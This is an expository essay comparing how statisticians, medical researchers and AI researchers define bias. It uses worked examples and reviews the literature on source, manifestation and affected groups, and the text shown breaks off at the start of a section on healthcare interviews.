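# Definitions of bias in AI: source, manifestation, affected groups, and the dispute over error and injustice

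## Meanings of bias in statistics, medical research and machine learning

Computer scientists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers do not all mean the same thing by bias in artificial intelligence. A hospital's model may miss a disease more often in women than in men. A bank's model may repeat the prejudices of the loan officers whose past decisions it learned from, and an image classifier may misclassify any snowmobile that is indoors. People would call each of these bias. Definitions of AI bias mostly state where the bias comes from, how it shows itself and whom it affects. They differ on whether it is a technical error, a moral wrong, or a departure from whatever standard someone has chosen.

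Part of the disagreement is older than AI. Statisticians, medical researchers and computer scientists had each given the word "bias" a technical meaning before there was much worry about unfair algorithms, and writers on AI adopted these meanings along with the everyday one. In some of these meanings, bias is a fault, but in others it is something a system cannot work without.

### How a model learns

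Most of the systems in question come from inductive learning, in which a program works out a general rule from examples. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with bank loans. The training set pairs each past applicant's features (income, credit history, family status and so on) with a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, here "approve" or "reject". Training searches a family of formulas for the one whose predictions differ least from the labels, usually measured by the sum of the squared differences. The bank then gives the trained model a new applicant's features and gets back a recommendation.

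The label is often a stand-in. A hospital that wants to find the patients in most need of care has no column for "need" in its records, so it may train a model to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost is then a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters. (Hellström and colleagues use "proxy" differently, for a feature such as area code that correlates with race so strongly that a model can still favour one race after its designers have deleted race from the data.)

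For yes-or-no predictions such as a diagnosis, one basic measure of success is sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly flags. If 100 patients have the disease and the model flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80 per cent. Researchers often compare such figures across protected groups, which share a characteristic that society singles out as important for equal treatment, such as race, gender, religion or disability. Income is not one of these characteristics. Hellström and colleagues point out that people accept rejecting applicants for low income but call it discrimination to reject them for their ethnicity, although the two are technically the same operation.

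### Prejudice

The clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson, in *A Word About Evidence*, traces the English word "bias" to the French *biais* and the middle of the 16th century, when it meant a slanting line. Players of bowls applied it to the lopsided shape that makes a bowl run in a curve. This bias is a property of the equipment, and a good player allows for it. Shakespeare used the word eleven times, mostly figuratively, and the figurative use led to the meaning most people now know, an inclination and hence a prejudice.

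Public Health Post's *Bias*, an essay on bias in science, describes the everyday word as derogatory because it suggests a belief that is both unfounded and unfair. Hellström and colleagues quote a similar legal meaning, judgement based on preconceived notions instead of an impartial look at the facts. Calling someone biased in this everyday sense therefore means both that they have not looked at the facts properly and that someone else is treated unfairly. The two faults occur together in ordinary cases of prejudice, but in the technical meanings one can be present without the other.

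### The bias of an estimate

Statisticians adopted the word around the start of the 20th century. An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data, and its bias is the average guess, over all the samples one might have drawn, minus the truth:

bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E is the expected value, or long-run average. If a scale's readings for a 70-kilogram man average 72 kilograms, its bias is 72 − 70 = +2 kilograms. Single readings will fall on either side of 72, and averaging more of them does not remove the 2-kilogram bias.

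An estimate can be biased even when every measurement is perfect. *Word of the Week*, a glossary column for data scientists, gives the textbook example of the variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Suppose half of a population are 0s and half are 2s, so the mean and variance are both 1. A random sample of two numbers has a variance of 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and each happens half the time. The average estimate is therefore 0.5, a bias of −0.5. Dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n, where n is the sample size, removes the bias, because the two possible estimates become 0 and 2, which average 1.

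Freedom from bias is not everything, though, because bias is only one part of error. Suppose that an outcome y equals some true function f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². Write f̂(x) for the prediction of a model trained on one random training set, and f̄(x) for the average prediction over all possible training sets of that size. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

E[(y − f̂)²] = (f̄ − f)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + σ²

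These are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. The split comes from writing the gap y − f̂ as (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂) and squaring it. The cross-products average to zero because the noise in a new outcome averages to zero and is independent of the training data, and because deviations from a mean average to zero.

No model can reduce the error caused by noise. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, include no noise term because they measure error against the true function f. Their example of bias is a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave. The average line does not follow the wave's curves, no matter how many training sets are drawn.

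If the biased scale's readings have a variance of 9, its expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, or 4 + 9 = 13. A scale with no bias and a variance of 25 has an expected squared error of 25, so the biased scale is the better choice for weighing the man only once. Statistical bias is therefore always an error on average, but not always a reason to reject a method. It also has nothing to do with fairness as such, since the scale may add 2 kilograms to everyone.

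The arithmetic is less tidy when a prediction can only be right or wrong. Dietterich and Kong count a case as a bias error if more than half of the models trained on different samples would get it wrong, and they treat the rest of the error rate as variance. Oddly, this makes variance negative on cases that most models get wrong, because deviating from the majority reduces the error. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* argues that all such schemes have only an intuitive relation to the original squared-error decomposition, and offers a general definition that covers both squared error and right-or-wrong scoring. Even in the exact sense, a model's bias depends on how its mistakes are scored.

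### Bias in a medical study

Medical researchers kept the statisticians' idea of bias as an error in one direction, and added an interest in its causes. Aronson collected 15 published definitions of bias. One, from James Schlesselman's 1982 textbook on case-control studies, describes a systematic error in a study's design, conduct or analysis that leads to a mistaken estimate of how an exposure affects the risk of a disease. Ten of the 15 definitions call the error systematic, and nine mention truth. Aronson prefers not to assume a definitive truth and suggests comparing a result with what the study would have found without the bias, though this is somewhat circular on its own.

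*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017), a chapter in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, distinguishes bias from imprecision by what would happen if the same study were repeated many times. The study is biased if the results would be wrong on average, and only imprecise if they would be right on average but vary widely.

Bias can enter a clinical trial when the doctors who enrol patients can foresee which treatment the next patient will receive. Even with the best intentions, they may hold back the sickest patients when the new drug is due, which makes the drug look better than it is. This is selection bias, a difference between the groups that exists before treatment begins. Higgins and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis of pregnancy and childbirth trials, which found that trials that concealed the sequence of treatments poorly, or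 described the concealment poorly, reported exaggerated effects compared with the rest. In another study, the same flaw can produce an underestimate.

Bias in this sense is a fault in the result, and sources disagree about whether it also implies a fault in the researcher. Higgins and colleagues say it does not, because a team may work to the highest standards and still be unable to hide from patients which treatment they are getting. They prefer the term "risk of bias", since a study with a flawed method can still reach the right answer. The sociologists Hammersley and Gomm, in a 1997 definition that Aronson includes, reserve the word for "systematic and culpable error", which the researcher ought to have noticed and reduced. Aronson's own definition agrees with Cochrane's. It attributes the distortion to a design problem, an interfering factor or a judgement, so prejudice is only one possible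 cause.

The epidemiologist David Sackett listed 56 types of bias in 1979. In *When I use a word... Lists of biases and a catalogue*, Aronson (2025) put the total from the combined lists at about 150.

Writing on healthcare AI adopted this meaning, sometimes with changes. Gurupur and Wan (2020), in *Inherent Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems for Healthcare*, quote the formula about design, conduct and analysis as a definition of "information bias" and apply it to AI, reasoning that an AI system is an information system. In epidemiology, "information bias" has a narrower meaning, bias caused by measurement errors, so their argument relies on the shared word "information". Their practical point, that a system drawing its knowledge from published studies will take on the errors in those studies, does not depend on that argument.

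### Inductive bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias neutrally, as "any basis for choosing one generalization" over another, apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in Dietterich and Kong). Gordon and desJardins later broadened this definition. Authors now usually say "inductive bias" to distinguish this meaning from the others.

A learner needs a bias to make predictions beyond its training data. Suppose the data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6, and the learner must predict what goes with 4. The formula 2x fits the data and gives 8. The formula 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits and gives 14, and multiplying the added product by a suitable number can produce any other answer, so the data alone cannot determine which is right. A learner that answers 8 does so because it considers only straight lines, which Dietterich and Kong call an absolute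 bias, or because it tries simple formulas first, which they call a relative bias. Without either, the learner has no reason to prefer any of the functions that fit the data, and together those functions make every future outcome equally likely.

Inductive bias is therefore not a fault in itself, but a particular inductive bias may suit a problem badly. Dietterich and Kong tested C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify cases by testing one feature at a time. On a graph of two features, these tests draw only vertical and horizontal boundaries between classes. On a problem with six classes and slanting boundaries, C4.5 made 2,834 errors on average, of which 1,788 were statistical bias and 1,046 variance. When they strengthened its inductive bias by preventing it from growing large trees, variance fell to 195, but statistical bias rose to 4,281 and the total to 4,476. On another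 six-class problem, where the true boundaries were vertical and horizontal, C4.5 averaged 17 errors and none came from statistical bias, which shows that a learner can have a strong bias in Mitchell's sense without having any statistical bias.

### The bias term in a neural network

A neural network consists of many small units. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, b, and passes the sum on, usually through another function. Engineers call b the bias term, a usage that came from electronics, according to *Word of the Week*. A single unit that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit would compute 1.8 × C + 32, and its bias is the 32. Without the constant, the unit could only give 0 for an input of 0, whatever its weights. Training adjusts b along with the weights. The term implies no fault and no preference between people, and a statement that a network "has biases"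 may refer only to these constants.

### Early maps of the meanings

By 2020, Hellström and colleagues had surveyed the machine-learning literature and drawn up a taxonomy of biases, arranged by the stage at which each one enters. The first, historical bias, is an unwanted pattern in society that even perfectly accurate data will contain. Other biases enter when the data is created. Specification bias comes from designers' choices of features and labels, measurement bias from errors by instruments or observers, sampling bias from over- or under-representing some people, and annotator bias from prejudices that human labelers may add. Data may also include the output of another biased system, which Hellström and colleagues call inherited bias.

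Inductive bias belongs to the learning stage, along with less familiar types such as uncertainty bias. For example, a bank may reject every application on which its model's confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence is normally lower when there is less data, so a group with few past applicants is rejected more often.

They distinguish all of these from model bias, which is the bias observed in the finished system. Most of the work they surveyed on model bias concerned social discrimination, and they found nine statistical conditions for its absence, some of which no model can satisfy at the same time.

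The phrase "biased data" has two incompatible uses. *Word of the Week* notes that statisticians call data biased if the data misrepresent the population, while some people in machine learning call data biased if the groups in them differ in size. If a population is 90 per cent one group and 10 per cent another, a sample split evenly between the two is biased in the first sense but not the second.

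Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, sort bias into three kinds by whether and how it is harmful. Productive bias is inductive bias, which every learning algorithm needs. Erroneous bias is systematic error from a faulty assumption, such as that the training data resemble the real world. Discriminatory bias is unfair behaviour towards a group or an individual. The last two kinds overlap. Hellström and colleagues mention a passport robot in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it registered his eyes as closed, possibly because it had been trained on too few Asian faces. If that was the cause, the case is an example of both erroneous and discriminatory bias.

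Hellström and colleagues also argue that bias at an early stage does not always make the finished model worse. An annotator who approves "too many" loans for a group that the bank has treated badly is biased, but that bias may be useful. An engineer can also restrict the search during training to formulas that make mistakes equally often for men and women. This restriction is an additional inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, and its purpose is to reduce model bias.

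## Three elements that recur in definitions of AI bias

Hellström and colleagues sorted biases by the stage at which they enter a system, while *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) compared how researchers define bias. The three researchers, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, were assigned to look for bias in the clinical data of AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish national project that develops AI for diseases of old age. They found no standard definition, but the definitions in the literature tended to converge on three elements: the source of the bias (such as an algorithm, a system or an error), its manifestation (such as discrimination, unequal impacts or wrong predictions) and the affected parties (individuals, patients or underrepresented groups).

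### Four definitions

Their evidence is a table of four definitions, with each element marked in a different colour. In *Algorithmic bias*, a review for information systems researchers, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei (2021) say that algorithmic bias occurs when an algorithm's outputs favour or harm some individuals or groups more than others "without a justified reason". In *Ethical and Bias Considerations in Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, written for pathologists, Hanna, Pantanowitz and colleagues (2025) define bias as unfair and systematic favouritism or prejudice in an AI system, and say that it can lead to discrimination.

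Panch, Mattie and Atun (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias*, offered what they called the first definition of algorithmic bias for health systems. In their definition, it occurs when using an algorithm compounds existing inequities in any of seven characteristics, including socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, and so makes health systems more unequal. Koçak, Ponsiglione and Stanzione (2024), in *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, define bias as systematic errors that make a model's predictions differ from the truth and that may harm "all or some patients".

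Going by the wording alone, the definitions divide up as follows.

| Definition | Source | Manifestation | Affected parties | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei | an algorithm's outputs | unequal benefit or disadvantage | certain individuals or groups | why the outputs are unequal |
| Hanna and colleagues | AI systems | favouritism or prejudice, possibly discrimination | nobody | who suffers, and where the prejudice comes from |
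| Panch and colleagues | use of an algorithm, plus existing inequities | greater inequity in health systems | seven characteristics, but no people | which people are on the losing side |
| Koçak and colleagues | systematic errors | distance between prediction and truth | all or some patients | what causes the errors |

The source is the vaguest of the three elements. "An algorithm's outputs" and "AI systems" are places to look for bias, but naming them doesn't explain what went wrong there. Only Panch and colleagues trace bias back to inequities that existed before the software.

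Koçak and colleagues' definition shows that the elements can overlap. A distance between prediction and truth is itself an error, so the definition seems to make errors the source of errors. Arias-Duart and colleagues similarly list "errors" as an example of a source and "prediction errors" as an example of a manifestation. Koçak and colleagues' definition makes sense if the first errors are in the data or the design, such as wrongly labelled scans, and the later ones are in the predictions. But in the body of the same article, they give the statistical meaning of bias, which includes neither a separate source nor patients.

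The definitions differ most in the affected parties they name. Hanna and colleagues' definition names none, although discrimination implies that someone is disadvantaged. Panch and colleagues' list of characteristics omits age and place of residence, so on a literal reading their definition does not cover an algorithm that serves old or rural patients badly, unless those patients are also poorer or differ in some other listed way. Their definition also requires an existing inequity, so it would not apply if an algorithm disadvantaged a group that had previously done well.

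### Four more definitions

Definitions from outside the table omit more of the three elements. *Bias recognition and mitigation strategies in artificial intelligence healthcare applications* (Hasanzadeh, Josephson and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as any "systematic and/or unfair" difference in how a system generates predictions for different patient populations, if that difference could lead to unequal care. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) defines it as any "instance, factor, or prejudice" that drives an algorithm to produce differential or inequitable results. *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, uses the word for a difference in performance or treatment between people or subgroups. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, which concerns biomedicine, adopts a definition from medical research that refers to flaws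 in a study's design, conduct or analysis.

| Definition | Source | Manifestation | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanzadeh and colleagues | nothing specific | different predictions, possibly unequal care | different patient populations |
| Cross and colleagues | any instance, factor or prejudice | differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes | nobody |
| *Cautious optimism* | nothing | difference in performance or treatment | persons or subgroups |
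| *A survey of recent methods* | flaws in design, conduct or analysis | systematic error | nobody |

Even if a list of characteristics counts as naming the people affected, only three of the eight definitions contain all three elements: those of Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei, Panch and colleagues, and Koçak and colleagues. The manifestation is the only element that all eight share.

But the elements missing from a definition often appear in the surrounding text. Hasanzadeh and colleagues follow their definition with a list of the stages at which bias can enter. Hanna and colleagues group the sources into data bias, development bias and interaction bias, and Cross and colleagues trace bias to long-standing inequality and discrimination in health systems. Authors therefore agree more in their broader discussions of bias than in their definitions.

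Hasanzadeh and colleagues' definition joins "systematic" and "unfair" with "and/or", so a difference counts as bias even if it is systematic but fair, or unfair but not systematic. Someone who thinks of bias as a technical error and someone who thinks of it as an injustice could therefore both accept the definition and still disagree about what bias is.

### Where bias enters

Authors say much more about the sources of bias when they classify biases than when they define the term. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine papers that sort these sources by stage in the life of an AI system. All nine include stages for data, model building and deployment. Five add an earlier stage, in which developers choose and frame the problem, and two add monitoring after deployment.

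The extra stages matter because a checklist that begins with the data doesn't prompt anyone to question the problem itself. Koçak and colleagues note that a badly chosen clinical need or research question will distort every later step. At the other end of the process, a model can go wrong even if nobody has changed it. Hasanzadeh and colleagues give the example of the switch from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, after which the number of identified opioid-related hospital stays rose notably. A model trained on the old codes would apply an outdated interpretation of the records.

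Some of the agreement between the nine papers depends on how one matches their stages. Hasanzadeh and colleagues use "post-processing" to mean clinical deployment. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei use it to mean recalibrating a model's outputs to make groups more equal, which engineers can do before any doctor sees the system.

Authors agree even less on the names of individual biases. Moldovan, Vescan and Grosan, in *Healthcare Bias in AI*, reviewed 97 papers and found that some authors use "representation bias" for what others call "sample bias" or "selection bias". The same name can also refer to different biases. In Koçak and colleagues' glossary, institutional bias means systematic error from differences in practice, protocols or equipment between institutions, so two hospitals could produce it just by using different scanners. Arias-Duart and colleagues cite the same glossary but interpret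 institutional bias as a mixture of historical inequality and the use of general data that overlook marginalised groups.

For their own cases, Arias-Duart and colleagues used three categories from a framework that Harini Suresh and John Guttag published in 2021. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain the same categories with examples:

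- **Historical bias**, as for Hellström and colleagues, is a pattern already present in society. When only 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, an image search for chief executives showed mostly men.
- **Representation bias** comes from how researchers define and sample a population. ImageNet, a widely used collection of images, draws heavily on Western countries.
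- **Measurement bias** comes from how they choose, use and measure a feature. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, took earlier arrests, and even arrests of friends and family, as proxies for how dangerous someone is. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there, which means that an arrest record partly measures police activity.

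The distinction is useful in practice because the remedies differ. Collecting more data of the same kind may correct a poor sample, but it only measures a historical inequality or a bad proxy more precisely.

### Cases from the ageing project

The clearest case in the Spanish project comes from a study of hearing loss, in which the researchers recorded participants' occupations using a standard list that had no category for homemakers. When they added one, it covered 35 per cent of the women and none of the men. Occupation matters in such a study because noisy work can damage hearing. Without the category, the data misdescribed these women's work, and a larger sample recorded with the same list would have misdescribed more women.

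Arias-Duart and colleagues call this labelling bias, a type of measurement bias, although occupation here is a feature, not the outcome a model would predict. One could also call it historical bias, since the list presumably reflects an old assumption that housework is not an occupation. They note that their categories overlap.

The healthy volunteers also tended to be younger than the patients, because few old people are free of the diseases in question. A model could then learn to recognise age instead of disease. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are over 70, but only 20 of 100 healthy volunteers are. A rule that labels everyone over 70 ill and everyone else healthy gets 80 patients and 80 volunteers right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. In a clinic where everyone is over 70 and half are ill, the same rule's accuracy is 50 per cent.

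In the Alzheimer's study, the women were also younger than the men, by an average of two years among both the healthy participants and the Alzheimer's patients, and four years among people with mild cognitive impairment. A model might mistake part of this age difference for a sign of disease.

Other cases concern who took part. Most participants lived in cities, where the hospitals were, and one study collected its data at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. In the hearing study, the comparison group had more education than the others. Educated people often have quieter jobs, so a model could confuse the effects of noise with those of a disease. Most of the participants also had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer, so the findings may not hold for people with other implants.

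The implant case is a good test of the definitions because the people who might lose out, those whose implants came from another company, are not a disadvantaged group in any ordinary sense. They could count as "some patients" under Koçak and colleagues' definition, or as a group under Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's, but Panch and colleagues' list does not include them.

Arias-Duart and colleagues relied on interviews with people in the project and a limited analysis of metadata. They report no trained model that performed worse for homemakers, rural patients or anyone else. In each case, the source of bias is documented and the affected groups are easy to guess, but the manifestation is predicted rather than observed.

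### The feedback loop

Mehrabi and colleagues describe bias as a loop, whereas a list of stages suggests that it travels one way, from the data through the model to the people it affects. In the loop, the outcomes of a model's decisions go into the data for the next round of training. For example, people can only click on the search results they see, and they click more on those near the top. If the search engine treats clicks as evidence of quality, its current ranking influences the next one. Mehrabi and colleagues define 23 types of bias and place them on the arrows between data, algorithm and user.

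Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei describe the same mechanism in policing. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but the police send 60 per cent of their patrols to one and 40 per cent to the other. If officers discover offences in proportion to their patrols, they might record 60 in the first district and 40 in the second. A program that assigns patrols according to these records will repeat the 60–40 split, and the new records will seem to justify it. The gap in recorded offences will persist even though both districts have the same number of actual offences. If the program sends extra patrols to the district with more recorded offences, the gap will grow.

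In such a loop, the unequal records result from one decision and influence the next, so whether an observer classifies them as a manifestation or a source of bias depends on where in the loop the observer starts.

### Cause or result

Writers use "bias" for both the cause and the result. Cross and colleagues define it as something that drives an algorithm to inequitable results, whereas Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei define it as a result that appears in the outputs. Some authors use both meanings in one sentence. Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall (2024), in *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease*, write that several sources of bias can culminate in algorithm bias, which they define as systematic and repeated errors that produce unfair outputs and can compound existing inequities. Mehrabi and colleagues say that biased predictions stem from biases in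 data or algorithms.

The three-element scheme implies another meaning of bias. If bias has a source and a manifestation, it ought to be something between them, as an infection lies between the virus and the cough. The best candidate is the trained model's tendency to treat certain cases in a certain way, whether or not such a case ever arises. Hanna and colleagues come closest to this meaning, because they place the prejudice in the system and say only that discrimination can follow.

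Whether "bias" means a cause or a result affects what evidence is needed to find it. Mihan and colleagues describe a model that looked for heart valve disease in the electrocardiograms of 77,163 patients. The researchers measured it by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 for those over 80. This difference is itself the bias if the word means a result, but only a symptom if the word means a cause, which the researchers would still have to find.

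Removing a suspected cause may also fail to remove the result. In another study that Mihan and colleagues cite, models for predicting heart disease and stroke in 109,490 patients missed more of the future cases among women than among men. Neither deleting the protected characteristics from the data nor resampling to adjust group sizes helped significantly. Resampling by the proportion of cases reduced the difference between the sexes but not between races, and made the models less accurate.

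By contrast, researchers in Belgium trained a model to detect a hidden heart rhythm disorder and got steadier results when they matched patients and healthy people for age and sex. The Spanish project found this kind of matching hard to do. Researchers should test in each case whether a flaw in the data leads to a flaw in the predictions.

Hellström and colleagues avoided much of this confusion by calling the result "model bias". Using separate words for the source and the manifestation also avoids it. An unbalanced dataset is then a possible source of bias, and nobody has to decide whether it "is biased" before knowing its effects.

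### Why the same elements recur

None of these authors explains why the elements recur, so any explanation is an inference from the wording and purpose of their definitions.

The simplest explanation is that most of the definitions describe a harm, and a full description of a harm includes a cause, an effect and a victim. Food poisoning, for instance, is an illness that people get from contaminated food. If so, authors who are not thinking about harm should leave out the victim, and they do. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives the usual definition of statistical bias, adds that it can occur without any prejudice, and mentions no one who suffers from it. Koçak and colleagues leave patients out of their statistical definition but include them in the definition they list among the main points for radiologists.

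This explanation does not fit perfectly, because Hanna et al. and Cross et al. clearly have harm in mind but mention no victims. It also makes the agreement among definitions less remarkable, since definitions of other harms, such as food poisoning, would contain the same three elements.

Copying certainly explains some of the recurrence. Moldovan and colleagues repeat Panch and colleagues' definition word for word and credit them. Mihan and colleagues' phrase about compounding existing inequities closely resembles Panch and colleagues' wording from five years earlier, though they may not have taken it from there. The definition in *A survey of recent methods* is almost the same as the one in Schlesselman's 1982 textbook, and Gurupur and Wan also applied Schlesselman's definition to AI. But copying also spreads omissions, and that definition still doesn't say who is harmed. Copying also can't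 explain what Panch and colleagues' definition has in common with Koçak and colleagues', because the two share hardly any words.

Reviewers can also produce agreement by their choice of papers. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei began with 227 articles and kept only those that were mainly about algorithmic bias and used the term for social biases that may lead to discrimination. They excluded, for example, an article on bias in predicting how soil absorbs water. This left 146 articles, and setting aside the highly technical ones left 56. They then concluded that all definitions of algorithmic bias involve a systematic deviation from some principle of equality. That may be true of the papers they kept, but they had already excluded those most likely to contradict it.

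The three elements may also recur because each serves a different practical purpose. Someone who wants to repair a system needs to know the source of its bias, an auditor needs a manifestation to measure, and a regulator or hospital needs to know whom to protect. This would also explain why some definitions are incomplete, because authors would spell out the element they needed and neglect the others. Cross and colleagues propose solutions for each stage of development, and they define bias as the thing to be fixed. *Cautious optimism* is a study of public views with no model to repair, and its definition does not mention a source of bias. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei wanted to know how people react to an algorithm's recommendations, and they define bias by the algorithm's outputs.

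Practical use fits the pattern best because it accounts for the differences between the definitions as well as the similarities. But it is easy to fit an explanation to so few definitions, and a fair test would need ones that nobody had looked at when proposing the explanation.

### The missing standard

The original observation has a similar weakness. Arias-Duart and colleagues present their four definitions as a selection but do not say how they chose them. They label two as general and two as health-specific, but one of the general ones, by Hanna and colleagues, comes from a pathology journal, so three of the four come from medicine. Two define "bias" and two define "algorithmic bias", which some authors distinguish. Mehrabi and colleagues, for example, use "algorithmic bias" only for bias that an algorithm adds to data that had none. To show that definitions in general converge, researchers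 would have to draw a proper sample, have several people mark the elements independently, and report how often those people agreed. Arias-Duart and colleagues claim only a tendency, and the table illustrates it well enough.

A more serious limit is that the scheme leaves out the standard against which bias is measured. All four definitions contain one. Koçak and colleagues measure bias against the truth, Hanna and colleagues against fairness, and Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei against equal impact, except where a difference is justified. Panch and colleagues' standard is partly the present state of affairs, because an algorithm compounds an inequity only if it makes it worse than it was.

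The standard is easy to overlook when it is treated as part of the manifestation, though it could be placed there, since "wrong predictions" implies a correct answer and "unequal impacts" implies a standard of equality. Arias-Duart and colleagues say that the four definitions imply a normative judgement that the outcomes are undesirable, unjust or detrimental. They connect this judgement with health equity, the absence of systematic health differences between socially advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Three of the definitions fit that reading. Koçak and colleagues' definition fits only in part, because it includes errors that harm all patients, and an error that harms everyone equally creates no difference between groups.

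The standard also changes within the Spanish project. In the Parkinson's study, Arias-Duart and colleagues describe the numbers of men and women as generally balanced and single out the shortage of women aged 80 to 89. They also cite evidence that men have about twice the risk of the disease, so a sample that mirrored the patients would contain more men. The standard for sex therefore seems to be equal numbers. For age, the standard is what a model might learn from the sample. They list the fact that most participants were between 60 and 79 as an example of age bias because a model might learn to rely on age, even though they note that this age range matches what doctors know about who gets Parkinson's.

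Panch and colleagues raise the same difficulty with an image search for "CEO" in which 11 per cent of the results were women, when women held 20 per cent of CEO posts in the United States. They ask whether the algorithm was biased or merely reflected the available data. The share of women in the results was 9 percentage points below their actual share of CEO posts and 39 points below an equal split. It matched the source data exactly if 11 per cent of the available pictures showed women. The algorithm, the search results and the women affected are the same in all three comparisons.

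## What AI researchers and health professionals mean by bias

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared definitions from authors who explained what they meant by bias. Many people use the word without defining it, so agreement among definitions may not extend to ordinary usage. Other researchers have studied how people use the word and found much less agreement.

### Eighteen research topics

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*. They searched databases and conference proceedings for English-language papers from after 2000 with "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, and kept the 6,520 that also contained a term from AI, such as "deep learning" or "data mining". They then ran a topic model on the abstracts, a program that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. It treats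 each abstract as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities, so "patients", "clinical" and "risk" may belong to one topic and "query", "ranking" and "documents" to another. People then have to work out what each topic is about.

Jarrahi and colleagues chose 39 topics based on a statistical test of how distinct the topics were. Because the program starts from random values, its topics can change from run to run, so they ran it three times and kept the 24 topics that were stable. They rejected six of these as incoherent or unrelated to bias. For each of the remaining 18, coders read the 20 most relevant papers and recorded what "bias" meant in them. Six of these 18 topics show the range of meanings.

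| Topic | What "bias" means | Wanted? | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network parameters | a constant that training adjusts | yes | none |
| Systematic preference | a lean towards promising solutions in a search | yes | none |
| Computer vision | the human habit of looking at certain parts of a picture | yes | none |
| Image segmentation | a distortion in MRI scans | no | none named |
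| Medical applications | anything that pulls a study's results away from the truth | no | patients, by implication |
| Fairness and discrimination | discrimination by gender, race or ethnicity | no | social groups |

The search preference comes from work on satisfiability problems, in which a program looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Researchers found solutions faster when they made the program favour promising changes instead of choosing at random. In computer vision, people tend to look at the middle of a scene, so a model that predicts where they will look does better if it also favours the middle. The bias in MRI scans is a physical fault. Scanners, especially older ones, can add a smooth signal that makes the same tissue look brighter in one part of the image than in another.

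Some fields use the word "bias" in different senses. Cybersecurity researchers, for example, use it when training data contain so few examples of a rare attack that a program overlooks it. They also use it for the constants in a neural network, which they tune to catch more attacks.

Jarrahi and colleagues sorted the 18 topics into four themes: algorithmic bias (five topics), application-specific bias (six), data bias (four), and social and ethical bias (three). They associate the first two themes mainly with a technical conception of bias as a persistent divergence from accuracy. The other two are closer to what they call a sociotechnical conception, in which bias is a departure from equality or fairness between social groups and arises from technology and society together.

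Their conclusion that researchers conceive of bias differently results partly from the search, which included every sense of the word. A paper on tuning "weights and biases" counted as much as one on racial discrimination. Using a word in different senses does not necessarily imply disagreement, just as economists and river engineers can both write about "banks" without disagreeing about them.

The topics also reflect what the papers are about more than what they mean by bias. Four of the 18 topics (classification, cybersecurity, systematic preference and information retrieval) have no form of the word "bias" among their 20 most typical words. Jarrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their topics partly follow "other logics in the corpus". Their two coders agreed on whether a topic was coherent in 91.7 per cent of cases, but on whether it was relevant to bias in only 75 per cent. If they judged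 all 24 stable topics, they disagreed about the relevance of six.

The themes are less reliable still. Systematic preference falls under data bias, which is on the more sociotechnical side, although Jarrahi and colleagues say that researchers in this area are often not concerned with how anyone will use their algorithms. Language processing falls on the technical side, although its typical paper shows that amateur fiction associates men with action and danger and women with appearance and domesticity. Jarrahi and colleagues say that the division is not rigid, but the number of topics on each side is still weak evidence of how many researchers hold each conception. The study shows that AI researchers use "bias" both for things they want to remove and for things they add on purpose.

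### Interviews about healthcare AI

Medical applications were among the three least prominent topics, and Jarrahi and colleagues did not search the medical database PubMed directly. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examines medicine more closely, through interviews by video or telephone with 72 people about the ethical, legal and social implications of AI in healthcare. The interviewees were 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers, 8 researchers, 7 entrepreneurs, 5 healthcare administrators and 3 consumer representatives.

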